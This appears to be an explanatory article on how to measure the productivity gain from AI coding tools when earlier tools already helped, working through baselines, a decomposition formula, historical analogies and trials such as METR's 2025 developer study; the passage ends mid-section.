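# Measuring how much AI tools speed up software research when earlier tools already helped

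## What is compared when someone says AI tools multiply research output?

AI companies and researchers often describe the effect of AI tools on software work by saying how many times as much engineers produce with them. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports one such figure from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

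The forty-five-fold figure is relative to Anthropic's own output in 2024, with the staff, software and machines it had that year. It measures growth between two periods, and better AI tools are one of several causes of that growth. It does not compare work with AI to work without it, because Anthropic's engineers already had AI tools in 2024, though much weaker ones.

### Three baselines

Uplift is the output people achieve with a given set of AI tools, divided by the output the same people would have had with a stated alternative, called the baseline. Three baselines are common, and an example with an imaginary team shows how much they can differ.

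Suppose ten engineers in 2026 finish 60 features a month using AI systems that write, run and test code. Without any AI tools, the same engineers would finish 20 in the same month. This is the no-AI baseline, and the ratio of 60 to 20 is the total effect of AI. If the team lost only its newest tools and kept the chatbots it used before, it would finish 30. This is the earlier-tool baseline, and the ratio of 60 to 30 is the incremental effect of the new tools. According to company records, the team finished 24 features a month in 2024. This is the earlier-period baseline.

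| Baseline | Features a month | Multiple for the 2026 team |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: same people, same month, no AI tools | 20 | 3 |
| Earlier tools: same people, same month, chatbots only | 30 | 2 |
| Earlier period: the team as it was in 2024 | 24 | 2.5 |

All three multiples are correct. The total effect exceeds the incremental effect because chatbots alone would already lift the team from 20 features to 30. The multiple of 2.5 is harder to interpret. Chatbots were already raising output in 2024, which makes the ratio smaller than the total effect. Since then, the newer engineers have learned the code and the company has bought faster test machines, which makes the ratio larger than the incremental effect. With more hiring or a simpler product, the ratio could have been 5 with the same AI tools.

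The right baseline depends on the decision. A company that wants to know what it would lose without any AI tools needs the total effect. To decide whether the latest upgrade was worth the price, it needs the incremental effect. An investor who only wants to know how fast output is growing can use the earlier period as the baseline, as long as nobody attributes the whole increase to AI.

Earlier-period figures are also common because companies can look them up. The imaginary company has the 60 and the 24 in its records, but nobody observed the 20 or the 30, because the team did not work that month without its tools. To get those numbers, someone has to run an experiment or ask people to imagine the alternative. Anthropic asked people in March 2026, when it polled 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent reported about four times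 the output they would have had without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That is an estimate of the total effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024, says the true effect was probably somewhat lower than fourfold.

### The tools people already had

AI help with programming arrived in stages, and the older tools mostly stayed in use as new ones joined them.

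Code completion came first. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests the next lines while a programmer types, and put it on general sale a year later. Chatbots followed with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers could now describe a problem in ordinary language, copy the code from the reply into an editor, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. Anthropic says its own staff worked this way from 2023 to 2025.

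A coding agent takes over that loop of copying and running. Some agents appeared in 2024, and Anthropic released its own, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a 30 billion revenue run rate*, Claude Code reads the existing code, plans steps, carries them out with ordinary development tools, checks the result and adjusts. The programmer sets the goal and decides which changes to keep. By 2026 such agents could work for hours and hand parts of a job to other agents.

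Anthropic leaves code completion out of its timeline. It describes 2021–2023 as a time of "people writing code and docs on laptops", like any other technology company, but programmers at those companies could have had Copilot for most of that time. The last full year before AI coding tools spread was 2020, and Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has no full year of records from before these tools to use as a baseline. An average for 2024 is even further from a no-AI baseline, because both code completion and chatbots were widely used by then.

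However, people did not all start using AI tools as soon as they were available. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. On average, the respondents had programmed for 12 years but had used AI for it for only 19 months, and coding agents for 7 months. For someone who started using AI 19 months before the survey, 2023 was a year without it, while a colleague may have used Copilot since 2021. An organisation's average for any past year combines the two. The median respondent estimated that in March 2025, the month after Claude Code appeared, AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. This estimate was recalled rather than measured, but it is some evidence against assuming that earlier tools gave no help.

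### Time, code, value and pace

A multiple depends on both the baseline and what is counted, and people who quote multiples count at least four different things.

Time on a fixed task is the easiest measure to interpret. In an experiment that ran from February to June 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI (METR 2026). Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and the tasks people do change when the tools change. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* gives the example of basic React components, the building blocks of many web pages. Engineers spent a good deal of time writing these by hand until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated the work, and then they moved on to other things. The measured effect of AI can therefore differ considerably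 depending on whether a test uses the old tasks or the new ones.

Suppose an engineer on the imaginary team has a list of jobs that would take 90 hours without AI and takes 30 with it. Because agents make it quick, she also builds an interactive dashboard in 3 hours. It would have taken her 60 hours by hand, and she would never have started it. AI makes her 3 times as fast on her original list. If the dashboard is included, she did 150 hours of hand work in 33 hours, which makes her about 4.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much to the team as 3 hours of her ordinary hand work, she delivered 93 hours' worth of value in those 33 hours, and the multiple falls to about 2.8.

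In its survey, METR tried to separate speed from value, which it defined as whatever the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median gain in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the wording of the question. The value figures are closer to what most people want to know, but they are not necessarily more accurate, because respondents find value harder to judge than time.

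A company can count how much code it produces without asking anyone, but lines of code vary in value. Anthropic warns that a line count captures quantity over quality and almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People tend to overlook such warnings. For example, the headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presents a 45-fold increase in code as a 45-fold increase in productivity.

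Some figures that look like uplift are shares of work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development (R&D). Converting a share to a multiple requires a model. In the simplest one, AI does its share without using any human time and people spread the hours they save over everything else, so uplift equals 1/(1 − share). A share of 26% then gives an uplift of 1.35. But work that Claude "leads" under human supervision still takes some human time, so the uplift from that 26% may be lower than 1.35.

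The pace of research is a separate measure of how quickly a company or field advances, such as how soon it reaches the next level of model performance. It is also hard to define. Before METR and its partners could ask people to forecast the effects of faster AI research in the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), they had to develop a definition of "3X acceleration of progress". Pace also depends on more than labour. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, so a researcher who thinks up experiments four times as fast still has to wait for the chips.

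Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a formula for this that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of R&D = (labour speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Compute here means the amount of computation available for research, and both inputs are multiples of their starting level. If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower best guess of 1.75 for the same speedup, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4. Neither number is a measurement, but in both cases the pace of progress increases much less than the speed of each employee.

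This is how Anthropic could report 45 times the code in its prospectus and still say that "dramatically accelerated progress", as its safety policy uses the term, was yet to come. Redwood Research says the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Europa Press reported that Anthropic wrote it might reach this threshold imminently, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

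### Faster researchers or more researchers

The formula above takes the speed of labour as its input, and "three times the labour" can mean two things. In Kwa's definitions, a serial uplift of 3 is as useful as having every researcher work three times as fast at everything, and a parallel uplift of 3 is as useful as having three times as many researchers. For the imaginary team, the serial uplift is equivalent to ten engineers at triple speed, and the parallel uplift to thirty engineers at normal speed.

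Ten fast engineers usually get more done than thirty slower ones. Thirty people have to divide the work, explain it to each other and wait for each other's results, and some steps cannot start until others have ended. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates this with a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. Faster engineers shorten each human step in a round, while additional engineers help only where the work can be split.

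Forecasters often convert between the number of researchers and their speed using a power law, in which N times as many researchers are worth N^λ times the speed, with λ below 1. If λ were 0.5, thirty engineers would achieve as much as ten working at about 1.7 times normal speed. In that case, a reported threefold uplift could mean a speedup of about 1.7 or 3, depending on whether it refers to the number of researchers or their speed.

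People who estimate their own uplift may not distinguish between serial and parallel measures. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, which is close to a serial measure. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them, which is close to a parallel measure. METR expected larger answers to the second question, because people lose time when they split work, but it did not clearly find them.

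The choice affects how to read the fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll. Redwood Research treats it as a claim about serial uplift and finds it implausibly high. Its own low-confidence guess for Anthropic's staff is about 1.55.

### Measures of capability

Uplift describes people working with AI. To predict it, forecasters need to relate it to a measure of the AI systems themselves. Two such measures are common.

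The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, often 50%. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the AI system runs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, tests AI systems on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. Anthropic quotes horizons of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. This is a 180-fold increase in two years, or about seven and a half doublings.

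Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. It is the amount of training computation a developer would need to match the model using the training methods of some reference date, so it combines additional computation and better training methods in one number. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with ten times the computation of its old one, using new methods that need only a third as much computation for the same result. Its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

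Forecasters have fairly long records of time horizon and effective compute, and can extend those trends. They have only a few measurements of uplift, most of them recent and many based on people's own estimates. So they try to work out how much uplift rises with capability, for example with each doubling of the time horizon or each tenfold increase in effective compute. They can then use that rate to turn a projected capability into a projected uplift. In models of AI progress, higher uplift also speeds up AI research, which brings the next gain in capability sooner, so an error in the rate grows as the forecast goes further out.

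The rate depends on the starting uplift. If the imaginary team's uplift rose from 1.5 with the chatbots of 2024 to 3 with the agents of 2026, a forecaster who assumes uplift began at 1 will overestimate how much each doubling of the time horizon contributed.

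## What goes wrong if earlier tools are assumed to have added nothing?

Analysts who compare this year's output with an earlier year's rarely know how much AI helped in the earlier year, and often assume it didn't help at all. Kwa (2026), for example, treats 2021–2024 as the "pre-AI" period when estimating uplift at Anthropic, although staff there used chatbots during the second half of that period. This assumption can make AI look more or less useful than it is, depending on what the analyst observed and what they want to know.

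### One ratio and three unknowns

Let U0 be the total effect of the tools a team had in the earlier period, and U1 the total effect of the tools it has now. Let G be the team's no-AI output now divided by its no-AI output then. G therefore covers every change other than the tools, such as new staff, a larger codebase, different management or more computing power. In each period, actual output is no-AI output multiplied by the total effect of the tools. Dividing output now by output then gives the observed ratio, R:

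R = G × U1/U0

Company records contain R but not the other three numbers. All four are known for the imaginary team because its numbers are invented. The team finished 24 features a month in 2024 and 60 in 2026, so R is 2.5. If chatbots multiplied its output by 1.5 in 2024, it would have finished 16 a month without them. It would finish 20 a month today without AI, so G is 20/16, or 1.25. The total effect of today's tools is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying G by 3/1.5 gives 2.5, which matches R.

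But many other combinations also give 2.5. Perhaps the chatbots of 2024 added nothing, nothing else changed, and today's tools multiply output by 2.5. Or perhaps the new tools are no better than the old ones, and the whole increase came from better staff and faster machines. The record of features fits these explanations equally well.

An analyst who sets both U0 and G to 1 will estimate the total effect as 2.5 instead of 3. These two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one makes the estimate worse. If the analyst accounts for the factor of 1.5 that chatbots already contributed but still ignores the other changes, the estimate rises to 3.75. If they account for the other changes but not for the chatbots, it falls to 2.

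### Which way the error goes

Suppose for a moment that only the tools changed, so G is 1, and that the earlier tools multiplied output by 1.25.

One company finds that its output has doubled since it had only the earlier tools. With those tools, its output was already 1.25 times the no-AI level, so today's output is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times that level. An analyst who assumes that the earlier tools added nothing will report a total effect of 2 instead of 2.5.

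Another company has its engineers do some of this month's work without any AI and finds that they produce twice as much with it. The company can measure this total effect of 2 without knowing U0. But a manager who uses it to judge the latest upgrade will overestimate the upgrade's effect, because the earlier tools would have delivered part of the gain. With U0 = 1.25, the incremental effect is 2/1.25 = 1.6.

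| Observation | Total effect | Incremental effect | Error if U0 is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubled since the earlier tools | 2.5 | 2 | Total effect too low |
| Output is double what it would be without AI today | 2 | 1.6 | Incremental effect too high |

So the assumption is neither cautious nor generous in itself. It doesn't affect the quantity that the comparison measures directly, but it causes an error when someone converts that quantity into the other one.

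The fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff poll is a total effect, so it includes any uplift from models before Mythos Preview. If those models had given a twofold uplift, Mythos Preview would have added another factor of two.

The total and incremental effects can differ widely. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, estimates the cumulative effect of successive generations of tools on commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and rose to 180% with autonomous agents. The total effect after the last step is 2.8, but the incremental effect of that step is 2.8/2.4, or about 1.17. Someone who assumed the earlier tools added nothing would credit autonomous agents with the full 180% gain, when they added about 17%.

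U1/U0 can also misstate the incremental effect because U0 measures what the earlier tools did for the earlier team, and people get better at using tools. Suppose the imaginary team got only 1.3 from its chatbots in 2024, but would get 1.5 from the same chatbots now that it knows how to use them. Then U1/U0 is 3/1.3, or about 2.3, while the true incremental effect for today's team is still 3/1.5, or 2.

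### How far one observation can narrow the answer

If the unknowns cannot be measured, an analyst can at least put plausible limits on them. Rearranging the formula gives U1 = R × U0/G. Suppose output has doubled, the earlier tools gave somewhere between nothing and 1.3, and the other changes multiplied output by between 0.9 and 1.2. The total effect of the current tools is then:

| Help from earlier tools (U0) | G = 0.9 | G = 1 | G = 1.2 |
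|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.30 | 1.92 |
| 1.3 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 2.17 |

The total effect could be anywhere from 1.67 to 2.89. These are limits, not a statistical confidence interval. The effect reaches either limit only if both unknowns are at the ends of their ranges, and the limits are only as accurate as the guesses used to calculate them.

In this example, the two unknowns matter about equally. Knowing that G was exactly 1 would narrow the range to 2–2.6, and knowing that U0 was exactly 1.15 would narrow it to 1.92–2.56. The incremental effect is R/G, which doesn't depend on U0 and lies between 1.67 and 2.22. An analyst who wants to estimate the incremental effect from company records therefore needs a more precise estimate of G and can ignore U0.

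With these ranges, the highest estimate of the total effect is always about 1.73 times the lowest, however large the observed ratio. An eightfold rise in output, for example, would give a total effect of between 6.7 and 11.6. In practice, a larger rise has usually taken longer, which gives staff and machines more time to change and widens the range for G.

### What else changed in the meantime

Economists who evaluate public programmes know the problem of G well. The World Bank's manual *Impact evaluation in practice* describes the level before a programme as a "counterfeit" estimate of what would have happened without it. In its example, farmers harvest 1,000 kg of rice per hectare, then get small loans to buy fertiliser and later harvest 1,100 kg. The loans added 100 kg only if the farmers would have harvested 1,000 kg again without them. If there was a drought after the loans began, the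 farmers would have harvested less than that without them, so the loans added more than 100 kg. If the weather improved, the loans added less than 100 kg.

At a software company, faster test machines and more experienced staff push G above 1. An influx of new hires who do not know the code pushes it below 1, and so can a change in who counts as an engineer. Kwa points out that Anthropic's code figures are averages over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. If salespeople started to code a little with the help of AI, the average would fall even though nobody had become less productive.

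Statistical adjustment removes only some of this. The manual also works through a fictional health-insurance scheme, under which poor households' yearly spending on care falls by $6.59 per person. Adjusting for wealth, household composition and other recorded characteristics changes the estimate only slightly, to $6.65. But the country also had a financial crisis, which may have cut spending in every household at once, and adjusting for differences between households can't remove that effect. Similarly, an analyst who adjusts for each engineer's seniority still can't separate the effect of new AI tools from that of a new release policy if both began in the same month for everyone.

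Data from several earlier periods helps a little, because an analyst can see whether output was already rising before the new tool came. Meyer (1995), in *Natural and Quasi-experiments in Economics*, discusses designs with several periods and several comparison groups. Anthropic reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the later rise is less likely to have merely continued an old trend.

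Chatbots may have helped even though the record is flat, because each extra period has its own G and its own U0. Output would stay flat if chatbots did not help and nothing else changed, or if chatbots multiplied output by 1.25 while rapid hiring and a growing codebase multiplied it by 0.8. Engineers may also have spent the time they saved on something other than writing more lines.

Comparing people who have the tool with colleagues who do not, over the same months, removes changes that affect everyone but introduces differences between the two groups. *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution*, by a co-founder of a firm that sells this kind of analysis, describes a retailer that offered its software engineers an AI coding assistant in the second half of 2024. Engineers who used it completed over 40% more pieces of work than those who did not, but they had already been more productive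 before it arrived. After adjusting for this, the paper puts the gain at about 12%. This figure is the gain over working without the company's assistant, so if some engineers were already using their own chatbots, the baseline includes that help.

### Wagons or canals

The economic historian Robert Fogel faced a similar choice of baseline when working out how much railways had contributed to the American economy. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), he took the grain and meat that moved from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890 and asked what it would have cost to move them without railways.

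Moving a ton one mile cost less than a cent by rail and about 25 cents by wagon. If wagons had been the only alternative, moving 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat 900 miles would have cost $2.86 billion more. Adding livestock and road upkeep raises the saving from rail to about $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product.

But America also had rivers, lakes and canals, and boats charged less per mile than trains. On freight rates and distances alone, shipping by water would have been $38 million cheaper. Boats were slow, though, and many routes closed for five months a year, so Fogel estimated that merchants would have had to hold larger stocks, at a cost of $48 million. He added another $60 million for lost cargo, reloading, wagon trips to towns away from the water and public spending on waterways. After subtracting the $38 million, he found that the railways saved about $70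 million, or roughly 1% of national income by his estimate.

The saving against wagons is more than fifty times the saving against boats, for the same trains carrying much the same freight. Fogel considered the comparison with wagons trivial, because nobody would have used wagons where a boat could make the journey. The comparison with boats measures the incremental effect, which is what railways added to existing transport. It covers only long-distance shipments of four farm products, and Fogel warned that a small saving there would not prove that railways were unimportant.

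Fogel's argument also helps explain why everyone may switch to a new tool that is only somewhat better than the old one. Railways took most of the freight from the waterways within a few decades. Suppose a wheat merchant makes nine cents a bushel, and trains are two cents a bushel cheaper than boats. Switching raises the merchant's profit by 22%, so every merchant will switch, but the country as a whole saves only $3.3 million. Programmers may likewise abandon chatbots for agents within months because agents are somewhat better, so we can infer little about the size of U1/U0 from rapid adoption.

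An older technology may also keep developing if the newer one never arrives. *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* (Swisher, 2017) models an America that cannot build railways but can keep building canals, and would presumably have built more of them. Without coding agents, AI companies would probably have kept improving chatbots too. The earlier-tool baseline leaves out those improvements, so measuring against it gives agents a larger incremental effect than measuring against the chatbots that companies might have built by now.

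### When the comparison group uses a mixture

Fogel could choose the alternative on paper, but people in an experiment's comparison group choose their own, and they may not all choose the same one.

This happened in a trial of Head Start, the American government's preschool programme for poor children, which used a lottery to decide who was offered a place. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that children who attended because of the lottery scored about 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on tests after the first year. But about a third of these children would otherwise have gone to another preschool. Kline and Walters estimate that Head Start raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations for children who would have stayed at home, and by almost nothing for the others. The trial's figure of 0.25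 is an average of these two effects.

Kline and Walters suggest that the Head Start trial may have found smaller benefits than older studies because it measured a different quantity. Most of the older studies compared Head Start with care at home, while the trial compared it with whatever care families could find, which by then included far more preschools. Many people had instead taken the trial's modest results as evidence that Head Start did not work.

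A trial of coding agents can run into the same difficulty, so interpreting it requires knowing which tools the comparison group used. On the imaginary team, each engineer finishes 6 features a month with agents, 3 with chatbots and 2 without AI. Suppose a company with many such engineers gives agents to half of them, while a third of the rest continue to use chatbots and the others continue to work without AI. The comparison group averages 2.33 features, so agents appear to multiply output by about 2.6, which is between the incremental effect, 2, and the total effect, 3. If the company repeats the trial once everybody in the comparison group uses chatbots, the result falls to 2, although the agents are as good as before.

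### Why the effects of tools need not multiply

Tools often save the same work, so a tool's multiplier can depend on which other tools the team already uses. An analyst therefore can't measure each tool separately and multiply the results. Suppose another team's output is 100 without AI, 125 with code completion, 190 with an agent alone, and 200 with both. The third column gives the hours the team would need for a job that takes 100 hours without AI.

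| Tools | Output | Hours for the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Code completion | 125 | 80 |
| Agent | 190 | 53 |
| Both | 200 | 50 |

The agent raises output by 90% for a team with no other tool and by 60% for a team that already has code completion. Together, the two tools double output. If their effects multiplied, output would be 1.25 × 1.9, or about 2.4 times as high. Code completion saves 20 hours by itself, mostly on typing. An agent does most of that typing, so code completion saves only about 3 more hours once the team has an agent.

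The formula for R still holds, as long as U0 and U1 refer to all the tools the team uses in each period combined. If the team keeps code completion and adds the agent, U1/U0 is 200/125, or 1.6. If it drops code completion when the agent arrives, U1/U0 is 190/125, or 1.52. An analyst who took the 90% gain from a trial among people with no other AI and applied it to this team would overestimate the agent's benefit in both cases.

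Overlap also means there is no single correct way to divide a total effect among the tools. Code completion added 25 units of output and the agent added 75 if they are counted in order of arrival, but 10 and 90 if they are counted in the opposite order. Tools can also reinforce each other. For instance, if a chatbot helps people check code that an agent wrote, the two together could have a larger effect than the product of their separate effects.

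### When the assumption does no harm

If the earlier tools did very little, setting U0 to 1 causes little error. For example, if the true U0 is 1.03, the estimated total effect is about 3% too low, which is much less than the usual uncertainty about G. How close U0 is to 1 depends on the tools and on how many people used them.

An analyst can also choose an earlier period from before AI coding tools existed, which makes U0 equal to 1 by definition but leaves a longer gap between the two periods. A company that compares 2026 with 2019 doesn't have to estimate how much earlier chatbots helped, but it does have to account for seven years of hiring, new products and faster machines.

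The value of U0 also does not matter to someone who wants only the incremental effect and has a before-and-after ratio, or who wants only the total effect and has a good comparison with work done without AI today. Good comparisons with work done without AI have become hard to get. In METR's more recent experiment, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the measured effect is probably too low. A better estimate of U0 would not solve this problem, because it comes from measuring today's uplift.

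Forecasts are more sensitive to this assumption because they depend on how fast uplift has grown. In a simple model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. A starting uplift of 1.2 means only 15% more output than a starting uplift of 1.04, but its excess over 1 is five times as large. If uplift started at exactly 1, the excess would be zero and could never grow.

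## How much did earlier coding tools already help?

Researchers have run several trials of the coding tools programmers used between 2022 and early 2025. In one trial, programmers worked more than twice as fast with AI, and in another they worked about a sixth slower. The trials differ in who took part, what they worked on and what the comparison group could still use. An analyst who needs a value of U0 for an organisation therefore has to look for the evidence that best matches it.

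Most of the trials report how long a task took, so uplift is the time without AI divided by the time with it. If a task takes 20% less time with AI, the uplift is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If it takes 20% more, the uplift is 1/1.2, or 0.83.

### A small program from scratch

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. Each programmer was asked to write a toy web server, a program that answers requests for files. The researchers gave 45 of them, chosen at random, Copilot and a one-minute video about it. They timed each programmer until the code passed twelve automatic tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

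The programmers who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. This is 55.8% less time, or an uplift of about 2.3. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 9.

The comparison group could search the internet and read Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. ChatGPT was not released until five months later, so these programmers could not ask it to write the code. The trial therefore comes close to measuring the total effect of code completion on this task at the time.

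However, few programmers spend their days on such tasks. The participants did not have to fit their work into a large body of older code or satisfy colleagues. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) adds that a basic web server probably resembles a lot of the code the AI model was trained on. Three of the four people who ran the Copilot trial also worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

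### Code completion at work

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers before the rest. The companies designed and ran the experiments, Demirer told MIT Sloan, and the researchers analysed the data. Across all 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

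The main measure of completed tasks was the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Developers may split the same work into more pull requests when they use AI, which would raise the count without raising output. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* acknowledges that the results also vary between the companies. Figures from other companies vary widely too. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which people with Copilot completed tasks 42% faster, and a study by GitHub and Accenture in which pull requests rose by 8.7%.

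The 26% figure applies to developers who used Copilot, but some developers who could have used it didn't. A company's U0 depends on everyone's output. If 60% of a company's developers used Copilot and each gained 26%, while the rest gained nothing, the company's output would rise by about 16%.

It is less clear which tools the comparison groups used. *(논문 요약) The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, a Korean summary of the paper, dates the start of the experiment to September 2022 at Microsoft and July 2023 at Accenture. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so a developer without Copilot could still have pasted code into a chatbot, unless the company prevented it. If many did, the experiments partly measured what code completion added to chatbots, and the combined effect of the two tools could be more than 26%. According to the online appendix by Cui and colleagues, the researchers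 excluded one Microsoft developer who had adopted Copilot before the experiment began, but this does not address the use of other AI tools.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a more controlled trial with 96 Google engineers in June and July 2024. The engineers received ten unfamiliar code files and had to add a service that records messages, then update the tests and get them all to pass. Half used three AI features in Google's code editor: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a box for describing a change in ordinary language. The others switched these features off but kept Google's ordinary tools, such as code search.

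On average, the engineers took 96 minutes with the AI features and 114 without them. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that the features saved about 21% of the time, an uplift of 1.27. The 95% interval runs from 3% more time to 40% less, an uplift of 0.97 to 1.67, so the adjusted estimate is compatible with no effect.

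All of Google's engineers already had access to these features, and the researchers trained both groups in them before the trial. The comparison group was therefore people who might normally use AI but had to do one task without it. If some of them were out of practice at coding without AI, the measured uplift would be larger than it would be for people who had never used AI.

The two workplace estimates, 1.26 and 1.27, are close but don't necessarily confirm each other, because they measure different things. Cui and colleagues counted what people submitted in their ordinary work, while Paradis and colleagues timed a single task with different tools. Both intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could be far apart.

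At least one study, however, found that code completion made experienced developers less productive. During its preview, which began in 2021, Copilot officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares these languages with seven that Copilot did not yet officially support, such as Java and C. It attributes the loss to more maintenance and more technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. The result depends on the assumption that work in the two groups of languages would otherwise have changed in the same way.

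### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR's trial is the most detailed test of how earlier tools affected experienced developers. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged about ten years old and over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour.

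When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI code completion, chat and a coding agent, usually with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On the other tasks, METR forbade all generative AI, including chatbots, coding agents, and code completion that relies on a language model, such as Copilot. Developers could still use search engines, even though some use AI internally, and an older kind of autocomplete that mostly matches names already in the code. For example, if a program contains a function called "add_two_numbers", the older kind can finish the name after a few letters, while Copilot can write the function itself. The baseline was therefore close to how people programmed before 2021. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings.

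METR found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives METR's confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer. In terms of uplift, the estimate is 0.84 (interval 0.72 to 0.98). Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they expected it to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. That belief implies an uplift of 1.25, but the actual uplift was 0.84. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

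Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for replies (4% of their time), and check and clean up the AI's output (about 9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Some said the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line of code an old data format still needed.

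The slowdown appeared greater on the kinds of task developers knew best. On tasks where they had expected AI to save at least a third of the time, they were no slower with it. These comparisons rest on small numbers of tasks, and Becker and colleagues caution against relying on any one of them. Still, the comparisons suggest that METR's result may differ from Google's because METR's developers knew their code very well, while Google's engineers had to navigate unfamiliar files.

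A developer who is free to stop using AI may keep using it even when it slows them down, because they believe it saves time. Some developers also said that work with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial. An organisation's staff may therefore use a tool every day without producing more.

The trial also shows how counting code could mislead. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more code relative to the time they had expected the tasks to take without AI, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the 47% figure is accurate, they wrote about 24% more code per hour worked, even though they took longer to finish their tasks.

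One of the trial's two main limitations for estimating U0 is that it measured the total effect of everything the developers used, so it can't show what each tool contributed. The developers had AI code completion on most of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used Cursor's agent on 55% of those tasks and its chat on 48%. Code completion may have saved time while the agent wasted more, or the reverse.

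The result also may not apply to other people or projects. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. All six earlier studies they list, including the trials of Copilot and of Google's tools, found gains of between 21% and 65%. Practice may matter too. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, although one person is very weak evidence. Tools also improved, and METR later estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though the interval around that estimate includes no effect.

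### What changes if U0 is below 1

METR's result means the earlier tools may have made some people less productive. For those people, setting U0 to 1 causes an error in the opposite direction from the error for people the tools helped.

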